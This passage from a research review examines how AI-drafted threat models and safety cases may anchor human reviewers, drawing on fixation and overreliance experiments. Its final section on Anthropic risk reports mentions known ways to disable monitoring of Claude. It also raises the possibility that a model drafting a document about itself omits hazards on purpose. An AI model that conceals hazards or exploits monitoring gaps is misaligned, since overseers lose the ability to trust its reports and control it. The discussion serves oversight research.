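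The largest experiment on instructions suggests that they affect how much people copy examples more than how they search for ideas. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly (2018), in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, gave 303 people the same design problem, with instructions that ranged from strongly encouraging them to copy the examples to strongly discouraging it. Encouraged groups copied a lot. Discouraged groups copied about as much as people who saw the examples without instructions. That group copied no more than people who saw no examples, so there was little copying to prevent. Seeing the examples changed the number and type of ideas people had, whatever the instructions. Reviewers asked not to repeat an AI-drafted threat model might likewise comply but still look for hazards in the places it suggests.

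Two experiments had more encouraging results. Students had three minutes to list unusual uses for a car tyre. Some saw five common uses, such as a swing or a flower pot, some were told to avoid common ideas, and others received both or neither. Each group had 36 students.

In the first experiment, which presented the five uses in words, students who saw the list and were told to avoid it had the most original ideas. After the experimenters excluded the listed uses from every student's count, these students averaged 5.1 ideas, compared with 4.0 for the others, and their ideas covered 3.9 categories, compared with 3.2. Students who got only the list or only the instruction were no more original than students who got neither.

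The second experiment used photographs instead of words. This time, students who saw the examples without the instruction had fewer original ideas than students who saw no examples. Adding the instruction removed this loss but brought no clear gain over seeing no examples.

A threat model is text, so the first tyre experiment is probably the better guide, though text can cause fixation too. *Give design a break* reports that industrial design students became fixated whether they saw a picture of a solution or read a description of it. Koh and De Lessio (2018) found that people who read patents in order to avoid infringing them could still become fixated.

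These results suggest that a note saying "this draft may be incomplete" would do little. A better note might say that the draft already covers email fraud, and ask the reviewer to list harms to the refund agent's customers that involve no fraudster. But a reviewer who follows that note could miss a serious fraud that the draft also omits, so somebody would still have to recheck the fraud section.

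### Changing what the draft shows

Showing more examples helps only if they differ. The three example creatures all shared the features that students copied. Perttula and Liikkanen showed four dissimilar watering devices and found no extra copying, though their groups were very small. In a meta-analysis, Sio and colleagues found larger gains with fewer examples.

An overseer could apply this by showing reviewers conflicting drafts. For the refund agent, one draft might treat dishonest customers as the main danger, and another the agent's own mistakes. The disagreement would make it harder to treat either draft as definitive. But AI models tend to omit many of the same items, so both drafts might leave out the late warehouse records, and a reviewer who had read two long lists might feel even surer that nothing was missing.

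Showing unusual examples has better support, from both the meta-analysis and the egg experiment with the trained eagle. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests that an easy way to get them is to ask a model to answer as a particular person, such as "a software engineer who collects stamps". It adds that some personas work better than others. An overseer would have to check that the resulting hazards are realistic, since some may be unusual only because they could never happen.

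The same paper describes showing designers AI-made variants of a successful design, which keep its main idea but change its appearance. Designers can then learn why the design works without copying how it looks. This would be the wrong remedy for a hazard list, because reviewers who fixate on a draft about fraudsters who send emails keep reusing its main idea, and rewording the entries would leave that idea in place.

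Showing only the category headings seems more promising. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people encouraged to copy an example took more structural features from it than conceptual ones, which suggests that concrete details are the easiest part to reuse. But headings can still steer the search, just as a shared theme of hostility influenced the creatures people designed in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999). A reviewer given the headings "attackers", "ways in" and "stolen assets" might think only about attacks. The fault tree experiment also suggests that people make little allowance for a category that has no heading. It therefore matters a good deal who writes the headings, and it should probably not be the AI that wrote the draft.

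Another option is to show overseers only part of the draft. According to *Brief2Design* (2026), complete and highly polished AI outputs make people fixate on the solutions shown and discourage them from exploring on their own. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further. The first finding is about exploring new ideas, and the second is about checking answers. Reviewing a threat model involves both, so a partial draft might help reviewers find omissions but make them worse at catching errors in the entries.

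A draft could also list what the AI did not examine. No experiment appears to have tested this, but it might keep reviewers from taking an omission as a sign that all is well, as some mammogram readers seem to have done when a mark was missing. If the draft for the refund agent included the line "not examined: how warehouse records reach the agent", the reviewer would have a place to start looking. The AI can list only the gaps it recognises. To catch the others, somebody could compare the draft with a list of the company's systems from another source, such as the IT department's inventory.

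### Changing how people work

Taking a break is the simplest way to reduce fixation, but the evidence that it works is poor. When Smith and colleagues put 23 minutes between the examples and the task, the difference in copying between students who had seen examples and students who had seen none fell from 23 to 16 percentage points for creatures but rose from 10 to 16 points for toys. However, the students spent the delay on another design task instead of resting, and they had not yet begun the task on which they might have become stuck. The study therefore did not test the situation of a reviewer who works on a draft for a day and returns to it after a week.

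Building something may help more. Robert Youmans reported in 2011 that people copied less from an example when they used a physical prototype. A prototype can show designers that an idea fails, which a sketch seldom does. The equivalent for an AI system would be running it. If a reviewer sent the refund agent 200 emails from invented but honest customers, the reviewer might find some wrongly refused refunds, even if the draft didn't list that hazard and the reviewer hadn't thought of it. The emails would need to come from outside the draft's evaluation plan, or they would test only the hazards the draft already lists.

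Analogies and other ways of looking at the problem helped ten of the design teachers in Linsey and colleagues' experiment copy less from the petrol-powered press. The teachers received all of this material together, so the experiment cannot show which part helped.

Both techniques are easy to adapt to finding hazards, though nobody seems to have tested them for this. An analogy for the refund agent might be a bank that automates disputes over card payments. Restating the problem could mean replacing "how might somebody get money they are not owed?" with "how might somebody fail to get money they are owed?" The second question brings up wrongly refused refunds, which a draft about fraud would not suggest.

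Prompting people when they repeat themselves, instead of warning them at the start, can reduce fixation. In one version of the task of protecting a falling egg, Ezzat and colleagues (2017) told people to "search for another path" whenever they proposed a common type of solution, and people then gave fewer typical ones. Software could do this for a reviewer by pointing out, for example, that the last five additions all concerned email.

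The guide words in a HAZOP study already make reviewers change their line of thought. For a refund, "no" prompts a reviewer to consider a customer who is never paid, "more" one who is paid twice, and "reverse" one whom the agent charges by mistake. A reviewer can think of all three without help from the draft. Required answers may also have helped in the court experiment, but it had no comparison group without the form.

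Reviewers who ask another AI for analogies, restatements or categories could replace one source of fixation with another. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes people who used generative AI to design displays of their own health data. They often changed elements, requested additions or corrected features, but kept the AI's underlying structure. The paper suggests keeping the prompt history so that researchers can distinguish what people asked for from what the AI introduced and people then accepted. A similar record for a threat model would let an overseer see how many of the reviewer's additions were the reviewer's own ideas.

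### Making people think before they accept an answer

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions have concentrated on overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Adding an explanation to the answer often fails to reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced it only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Finding a hazard that the draft omits takes about as much effort as analysing the system without the draft, so explaining the listed hazards is unlikely to help overseers find the omitted ones.

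An alternative is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people and makes them think before they continue. It might delay the AI's answer or ask people to commit to their own answer first. The second approach also changes the order of work. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, which matters if reviewers can switch them off or click through them.

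Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who scored low for enjoying effortful thought. This is discouraging because people who dislike thinking hard about a draft presumably need the interruption most.

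Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like a document review, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another group said how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

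The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. As with the peanut press, people were poor judges of what had helped them, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing between methods.

A question about assumptions could lead a reviewer to an omitted hazard. Suppose the threat model for the refund agent assumes that the company's records are up to date. A reviewer who writes that down could easily go on to ask what happens when they are not, and then think of customers whom the agent refuses because a warehouse is two days late updating its records. But Ghosh and colleagues measured whether people accepted the AI's work too readily, not whether they found what it had left out, and a reviewer might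 reject a draft as inadequate without being able to name any missing hazard.

### AI-written objections to a safety case

In a related technique, reviewers of safety cases look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in the safety argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". For the refund agent, whose safety case relies on a program that blocks refunds above $50, a defeater would be that a fraudster could split a claim for $400 into ten claims for $40.

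Language models can write many of these objections. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 that an AI had produced for two real safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One objection was that the collider's case relied solely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the beam, and that this system could fail.

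Two safety experts scored each objection's account of what the flaw was, where it was in the argument, and why it mattered. Their agreement was poor, ranging from −0.02 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The objections may still have been good. For the cruise control system, one expert rated 73 per cent of the reasons specific and reasonable, and the other rated 67 per cent so. But they gave the same score to only 42 of the 75 reasons, about as many as they would have by chance. An overseer who asked one expert to remove the weak objections could lose many that another expert would have kept. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the scoring instead, but it learned from the experts' ratings, so it can make the scoring more consistent but can't show that the scores are right.

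Objections also tend to stay on the topics covered by the argument they challenge. If the safety case makes no claim about customers who write poor English, an AI that checks its claims one by one would have to challenge the scope of the whole case to raise that subject. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a warning by Graydon (2025) that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis, partly because some researchers use "defeater" to mean a hazard and others use it to mean a flaw in reasoning.

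Neither paper tests whether reviewers find more hazards after reading AI-written objections. They might, since an objection about split claims could prompt a reviewer to wonder what else the $50 limit fails to stop. Or they might treat the objections as a second ready-made list and consider the review finished once they have answered each one. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same safety case, giving only one group the objections, and counting the hazards each group finds that appear in neither document.

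Gohar and colleagues propose keeping a card for each defeater, including those the team rejected, to record who or what raised it, why it matters, where it applies and how the team dealt with it. They have not yet tried the cards with users, but the cards could help a later reviewer notice, for instance, that an earlier team dismissed the split claims when the agent handled ten refunds a day and that it now handles thousands.

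## Should the human or the AI go first?

An overseer who wants hazards from both a person and an AI can arrange the work in several ways:

- Draft-first: the reviewer reads the AI's draft before doing any analysis.
- Human-first: the reviewer writes a list unaided, then sees the AI's output and revises.
- Independent-then-merge: the reviewer and the AI each make a list without seeing the other's, and somebody combines them.
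- On request: the reviewer works alone and asks the AI for help when they want it.

The models described earlier mostly imply that people should search unaided first, and Tufano and colleagues advise showing reviewers an AI's code review last. Experiments that varied the order give this advice some support when people search freely. But people who have already written down an answer may ignore what the AI adds, and can then miss more hazards than if they had read its draft first.

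### Examples before or during the work

Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012), in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, tested when to show people examples. They had 81 people draw creatures for an Earth-like planet in two seven-minute sessions. People saw example creatures for 90 seconds before one session, before both or not at all. As in Smith and colleagues' experiments, the examples all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

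| When people saw the examples | Example features per drawing (out of 3) | Drawings per session | Creativity rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.39 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Before the first session | 0.57 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Before the second session | 0.52 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Before both sessions | 0.64 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Raters found the drawings more creative only when people had seen examples at the start. The researchers had expected late examples to be as useful as early ones and to cause less copying. People who saw examples late drew 4.1 creatures each in the first session and 3.1 in the second, so the examples seem to have slowed them down without improving their work.

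Kulkarni and colleagues encourage designers to look at examples early and often. But a hazard reviewer needs a long list more than a few creative entries, and people produced more when they saw examples late than when they saw them early. Over both sessions, people drew about eight creatures each without examples, seven with late examples and six with early ones.

A fixed schedule may also interrupt people who are still thinking of ideas. In *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues (2015) gave 97 people 15 minutes to invent products made from a fabric that can display video. People who received examples whenever they had stopped typing for 30 seconds had 13.8 ideas on average, compared with 8.8 for those who received them at the start and every three minutes. People who could ask for examples and people who had none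 both averaged 10.9. Only the gap between 13.8 and 8.8 was clearly more than chance.

The most novel ideas came from people who asked for examples, though this result may overstate how well the method works. The researchers excluded seven of the 26 people in that group because they had asked for examples once or never, and those who remained may have been more engaged with the task.

The best time to show an example may depend on how closely it relates to the problem. Siangliulue and colleagues describe an experiment by Tseng and others in which examples from distant fields helped people more during a break than before they started. *Overcoming Blocks in Conceptual Design* (2008) reports the same pattern, and adds that closely related information affected people's ideas even when they saw it beforehand. A draft threat model is closely related to the reviewer's problem, so it could shape the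 search from the start. An analogy from another field, such as banking, might be more useful after the reviewer has run out of ideas.

### Language models at the start or later

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest test of whether the person or the language model should go first. They asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write three arguments of their own first.

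People who began alone finished with 5.6 arguments on average, compared with 3.9 for people who had GPT-4 from the start. The gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). People who began alone also worked about 24 per cent longer, which accounts for part of the gap. Everyone had to submit at least three arguments, so those who began alone had already reached the minimum when GPT-4 became available, and any arguments they took from it were extra.

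People who began alone wrote arguments that overlapped less with GPT-4's. This was partly inevitable, since they wrote their first three without seeing its suggestions. Each person's own arguments were about as varied in either order, though slightly more so when they started with GPT-4. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that people who go first will produce longer and more independent lists, but no sign that they search more widely.

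A much larger experiment seems to contradict this. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three to invent products that combined two objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best, and 10 minutes checking the result. Some teams had a language model only while collecting ideas, some only while choosing and developing them, and some not at all. Experts rated the products 4.9 on average for teams that had the model early, 4.5 for teams that had it late, and 4.4 for teams without it.

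Huang and colleagues explain that teams had to choose which early ideas to keep for the final proposal, but had little time left to compare late ones. Teams with early access to the AI entered the second stage with about 20 ideas and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access entered it with about four ideas, asked the AI for more, and submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI.

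For a hazard list, that extra breadth is an advantage. The experts' score was an average across proposals, so adding a mediocre product lowered it, but adding a real but minor hazard doesn't make a threat model worse. The researchers calculate that a bonus of only 0.1 points per proposal would be enough for teams with late access to outscore teams without AI. The software also gave the AI different instructions at each stage, telling it to generate ideas in the first and refine them in the second. Reviewing a hazard list for gaps would be a different task.

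Teams without AI wrote down 3.9 ideas of their own in the first stage, and teams with early access wrote down only 1.3. This gap is weaker evidence of narrowing than it looks, because the researchers credited the AI with any idea that matched its output, even if somebody on the team would have thought of it anyway. In the earlier invented example, the same kind of scoring reduced a person's count from 26 to 8, by almost the same proportion, without any fixation. To measure narrowing, the researchers would have to count how many ideas each group found that the AI had missed.

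Order can also affect people's opinions of what they read. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read an AI summary and user reviews before saying what they thought of a product and whether they intended to buy it. The AI summary swayed people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. A safety reviewer may therefore do better to read test logs and incident reports before seeing an AI's severity ratings.

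### X-rays read before and after seeing the AI's answers

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is a medical imaging study that shows in more detail what happens when the AI is wrong. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 listed findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with each image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. The answers counted as correct came from a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists who had examined the images earlier.

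| | AI's answers shown at once | AI's answers shown after own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Correct answers | 91% | 90% |
| Real findings the AI missed that radiologists reported* | 73% | 75% |
| False findings the AI flagged that radiologists also reported* | 41% | 36% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*These rows cover only the types of finding on which radiologists usually agree.

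Radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately followed them more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The AI alone was correct 94 per cent of the time, so both groups would have scored higher by copying it.

The row for findings that the AI missed is the closest measure in these experiments to an off-draft detection rate. Radiologists who read the image first did only two percentage points better on these findings, and because there were so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 points worse to 18 points better. The form probably helped both groups, because it included questions about all 33 findings, whether or not the AI had flagged them. Overseers reviewing a threat model have no such complete list of questions.

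Mammogram studies give mixed support to using software as a second reader, where the human searches before seeing the software's marks. This order reduced missed cancers in Kunar's study. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study had also learned to work this way, but they still did poorly on cancers the software had missed. They did not have to record an answer before the marks appeared, so it may matter that reviewers write down the hazards they find before seeing the AI's draft. Otherwise, they can forget a hazard or talk themselves out of it.

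Experiments with non-experts have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which people performed slightly better when they had to predict an outcome before seeing an AI's recommendation. In a similar experiment, Fogliato and other colleagues detected no difference.

### When people ignore what the AI adds

The radiologists who read first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which is about 5 per cent of the answers that had disagreed with the AI. The published rates imply that they had reported roughly 770 findings that the AI had not flagged, and they withdrew only 18 of these, or about 2 per cent. In Siddique's model, by contrast, reviewers who see the AI's draft first drop 30 per cent of such findings.

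But the radiologists also rejected most of the AI's additions. By the same estimate, the AI flagged about 450 findings they had not reported, and they accepted 47 (about 10 per cent), whereas Siddique assumes that human-first reviewers accept 70 per cent. Many of the rejections were correct, because about half of all the AI's flags were false, but the radiologists must have rejected some real findings too.

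In the invented example with 50 hazards, the person finds 26 alone and the AI lists another 12. Human-first work reaches a total of 38 only if the person accepts all 12. A reviewer who accepts only 10 per cent of them ends with about 27, which is barely more than they found alone and well below the 34 they would reach by reading the AI's draft first. Human-first work is therefore better only if reviewers accept more than two-thirds (8 of the 12) of the real hazards that they missed and the AI found.

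Changing the default could help. The radiologists' form started with every finding marked "no", so accepting the AI's suggestion meant changing an answer they had already given. An overseer could instead keep every entry from both lists unless a reviewer gives a written reason to remove it. The final list would include more false hazards that somebody would have to check, but a reviewer could no longer drop a real hazard just because they preferred their own list.

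People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon their own work. In the product experiment by Huang and colleagues, only 5 per cent of the text submitted by teams with late AI access matched anything from the first stage, compared with 22 per cent for teams without AI. Teams with late access also submitted some AI ideas that never appeared in their chat. These teams had only a few rough ideas to give up, and their task was to choose the best, so hazard reviewers might behave differently. Still, a reviewer who has spent a day on a list could lose much of the benefit of going first by rewriting a polished AI draft instead of combining the two.

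### Extra time and borrowed framing

Human-first work can take longer. In the writing experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who began alone took about 12 minutes instead of 10. The radiologists who read before seeing the AI's answers were no slower, perhaps because those who saw the answers at once spent some time considering them. But the radiologists only had to fill in a form, whereas a hazard reviewer who starts with a blank page has to describe obvious hazards that an AI could have written up in seconds. Writing brief notes, then replacing them with the AI's fuller wording during the merge, would save much of this time.

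Going first takes people extra hours, and there is only weak evidence that the practice improves their later judgments. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study of 552 adults who practised checking health claims. Some saw an AI's answer first, while others began with the evidence. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer. Those who had begun with the evidence did no better, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. Every AI answer in the practice session was correct, so the study does not show whether starting with the evidence teaches people to catch an AI's mistakes.

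An AI that sees the reviewer's list may also follow its framing. If the list for the refund agent contains 20 kinds of fraud, an AI given it and asked for missing hazards may add five more kinds of fraud. The tools in two of the experiments may have had this problem. The software that Huang and colleagues used sent the AI the team's 100 most recent chat messages with each request, and the tool tested by Govers and colleagues sent it the notes already on the team's board so that it wouldn't repeat them. Neither paper tests whether this made the AI's ideas more like the team's.

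Running the AI twice would reduce this risk. It could first list hazards from the system description alone, then check the reviewer's list for gaps in a separate session. The extra run costs little, and the reviewer doesn't have to see the AI's list until they have finished their own.

### Separate lists from people

Research on groups also supports working independently and then merging the results. In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe compared people who brainstormed together with the same number of people who worked alone. After removing duplicates, they found that the people working alone had produced more ideas in total. The main cause was production blocking, in which group members forget ideas or decide not to mention them while waiting for their turn to speak.

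Govers and colleagues limited their risk workshops to seven people because of this problem. The problem is a good reason for safety reviewers to write separate lists before they meet, but a weaker reason to hide an AI's draft, because a document does not stop anyone from writing. More relevant to a draft is an experiment by Kohn and Smith, cited by Qin and colleagues, in which seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming reduced the variety of ideas and led to fixation.

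Working separately also makes it easier for junior staff to raise hazards. A junior warehouse employee who knows that returns reach the records two days late may not interrupt a meeting of security engineers to say so, but can easily write it on a list. The benefit lasts only if the meeting starts from everyone's lists. If the most senior person presents theirs first, that list may influence the group much as an AI's draft would.

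### Asking for help when needed

Help on request lets people decide when they have finished thinking for themselves. In the experiment with fabric displays, 15 of the 19 people who could ask for examples said they had asked when they ran out of ideas. But six said they had asked before they began, so for them help on request was close to seeing a draft first. Siangliulue and colleagues also point out that people may not notice that they are stuck. A reviewer who keeps thinking of new frauds would feel productive and might never ask for help finding other kinds of hazards.

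The workshops run by Govers and colleagues are the closest test of this arrangement on AI hazards. An earlier version of their tool added its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and patronising. In the final version, teams had to ask for the AI's ideas. One participant said nobody on the team wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas, and teams mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time. Fewer than a quarter of the teams' ideas came directly from the AI.

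The benefit was smaller for a specialised system than for the companion chatbot. When teams considered software that helps allocate donated kidneys, those with AI listed 46 risks and those without listed 42. The researchers noticed that the risks people thought of themselves tended to concern society and the long term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. One participant said that people became less critical of the AI when time was short, which is a drawback of asking for its help near the deadline.

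The kind of help the AI gives matters as well as its timing. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote an idea and then refined it with an AI. The variety of ideas fell when the AI led the work or made suggestions, but not when it asked questions. This analysis was exploratory and measured idea variety rather than omissions, but it suggests that a reviewer who has finished an unaided list could answer some questions from the AI before seeing the hazards it listed. For example, the AI could ask "Who could this system treat unfairly?" and leave the reviewer to think of people who write poor English.

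Many people would still rather have the AI go first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, in which ten employees each reviewed two real code changes. An AI assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and only answered questions in the other. The researchers alternated which change got which kind of help.

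The employees generally preferred the AI to lead, especially when the change was large or the code was unfamiliar. Some preferred to lead themselves when they knew the code well. One worried about missing other problems while concentrating on the AI's suggestions, and proposed looking for problems first and then asking the AI whether there were any more.

Aðalsteinsson and colleagues studied preferences and did not count how many defects people found under each arrangement. People in other experiments have misjudged what helped them, so a preference for AI-led reviews is weak evidence that such reviews work better. The preference still matters, because reviewers who dislike a human-first rule could get around it by reading the AI's draft first or by writing three token hazards to unlock it.

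### Open searches and fixed lists

For an open search for hazards, the evidence favours having reviewers and the AI make separate lists and then merging them. The case for reviewers writing something down before they see the AI's output is moderately strong, because several kinds of experiment support it and reviewers cannot copy a draft they have not seen. The evidence that this helps them find more real hazards is weaker. The writing experiment was small and did not check whether the arguments were true, and the radiologists who read first found hardly any more of what the AI had missed.

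The case for merging lists, rather than letting reviewers revise their own, depends mainly on how often eight radiologists accepted an AI's suggestions. Reviewers who trust their AI more might accept nearly all of its suggestions, which would make the two methods' results similar. But an overseer seldom knows in advance how readily a reviewer will accept suggestions, and keeping entries from both lists works either way.

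Order seems to matter much less when reviewers answer a fixed set of questions. The radiologists were about equally accurate whichever went first. The law students who checked court paperwork did better when they could see the AI's answers, but that study tested only one order. If reviewers must answer every question and can easily check each answer against the documents, showing them the AI's answers from the start is a reasonable way to save time. It makes more sense for reviewers to answer first when the questions rely on judgement, such as how severe a harm would be, or when the AI raises many false alarms.

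Most safety reviews involve both finding hazards and checking that they are tested. For the refund agent, a reviewer could spend the first morning listing hazards without the AI, merge that list with the AI's after lunch, and then use the AI's answers to check whether each hazard has a test in the evaluation plan. If the reviewer has only an hour, taking notes for ten minutes before opening the AI's draft would still record some hazards they might otherwise never think of.

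## How are AI-drafted safety documents reviewed in practice?

An organisation that has an AI draft a safety document usually wants to save its staff from starting with a blank page, so reviewers naturally start with the draft. In July 2025, for example, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and Microsoft announced that they would use AI to compile the engineering and safety reports that companies submit when they apply to build or run a nuclear plant. An engineer who checks such a report reads the AI's text before writing anything.

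How much this could narrow the engineers' search depends on what the AI contributes. If engineers have already analysed the plant and the AI only assembles their findings, they have searched for hazards themselves before seeing the draft. In Siddique's model, this kind of help barely changed coverage. If the AI also fills gaps in the analysis, the engineers are in the same position as someone reading a draft threat model.

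AI companies also use AI to write tests. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and writes scenarios to measure how often a model does it. The AI decides which situations the test covers. If asked to test the refund agent for unfair refusals, it might write 200 scenarios about customers with poor English and none about late warehouse records.

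The best-documented reviews are of the risk reports Anthropic publishes about its Claude models. The company supplies the draft, and other people or an AI review it. These reviews can show how reviewers work from somebody else's list of threats, but not whether it matters if an AI wrote the list.

### How the reports reach reviewers

A risk report sets out the dangers a company sees in its models and how far its safeguards reduce them. Anthropic called its 2025 pilot a risk report because the document described the existing level of risk, whereas a safety case might argue that the risk had reached a level set in advance.

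The pilot concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic (2025) sent the completed main draft to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then edited it in response to their comments. The edits mostly clarified the existing situation and added no safeguards. Both groups could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked them whether the removals were appropriate.

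METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was draft-first, meaning that METR read the draft without first listing the ways a model could sabotage Anthropic's systems. A human-first review, which starts with that list, would have taken METR time, and outsiders would probably have missed hazards that only Anthropic's staff could know about. But it would have shown which hazards METR thought of without help.

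METR later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the material from Anthropic included answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of the company's internal review. Asking questions lets reviewers go beyond what the authors chose to write. Reading the internal review could narrow their search, because METR's reviewers saw what Anthropic's had found before finishing their own work. If the internal reviewers had missed a hazard, reviewers who followed their draft might miss it too.

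METR's access to evidence has varied considerably. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive unpublished data.

| METR's review | Subject | Evidence from Anthropic besides the report |
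|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Some other material |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers to questions, draft internal review |
| May 2026 | February report: automated research and development | Included the evidence from the March review |
| October 2026 | August report: misalignment | None |
| November 2026 | August report: automated research and development | Extensive unpublished data |

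None of these reviews covered chemical and biological weapons, and that is where Anthropic later found a serious omission.

### A hazard missing from the February report

Anthropic pays contractors to chat with its models and judge the answers, and uses the results in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, blocked nothing on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that would have stopped someone seeking a weapon.

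Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) while this gap was open. The August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" (a place where harm could arise), and retrospectively raises the assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

A written threat model can omit a real hazard even when a company has worked hard on it. The threat model could have correctly described every step in making a weapon and still left out 50,000 people who could ask about those steps without a filter. But the omission doesn't show that the February report anchored its reviewers. METR (2026) examined only the section on automated research and development, meaning AI doing the work of AI researchers. It wasn't assigned to look for gaps in the biological safeguards, so its not reporting any isn't evidence of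 how well it would have looked.

Even a reviewer assigned to the right section might not have found the problem. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached anyone whose job was to review them. A reviewer working without a draft would have lacked this information too.

A required question such as "Who can use the models with the filters off?" might have helped either of them. Nobody needs to know about the setting to ask it, and an engineer would have had to check the systems to answer it. The required questions in the court experiment worked in much the same way.

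### Claude's 24-minute review

For the August report, Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment (models acting against what people intend). Anthropic asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model could search internal Slack messages, company documents and the codebase, and the review took 24 minutes.

According to The Next Web, the review opened by declaring a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but it included three criticisms:

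- Part of the assessment was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, although it could have published an abstract version.

The review also disclosed that senior staff had argued on both sides about whether to raise the risk level.

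Here the AI reviewed the company's document, rather than an overseer reviewing an AI's draft, but the review still started from a draft. The task also favoured checking over open-ended search. An AI can compare a report with thousands of messages much faster than a person can, and the second criticism shows how useful that is. If an evaluation has leaked into the training data, a model may do well on it because it has learned the answers, so a good result is less reassuring. But comparing a draft with what the company knew could not reveal a hazard that nobody there had recorded. In February, the same exercise might have missed the unfiltered platforms unless the model had happened to trace the setting through the code.

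Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile if it had had more time. A review just before publication can therefore find real problems but change little in the document. Running the same search before anyone drafted the section would have shown the authors the failures while they were still deciding what to write. It could also have steered them towards the AI's findings, so they would have needed to make their own notes first.

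The August report also contains something closer to an AI-drafted list of hazards. Anthropic knows of several simple ways to disable its monitoring of Claude's work inside the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, notes that Mythos 5 and other models did not name these weaknesses when Anthropic asked them to guess the most important ones. This is good news if the worry is that a model might exploit them, but a problem for an overseer who wants a complete list, because the models left out weaknesses their developer considered important. The models may have lacked the details they needed, but an AI that drafts a document about itself might also omit hazards on purpose.

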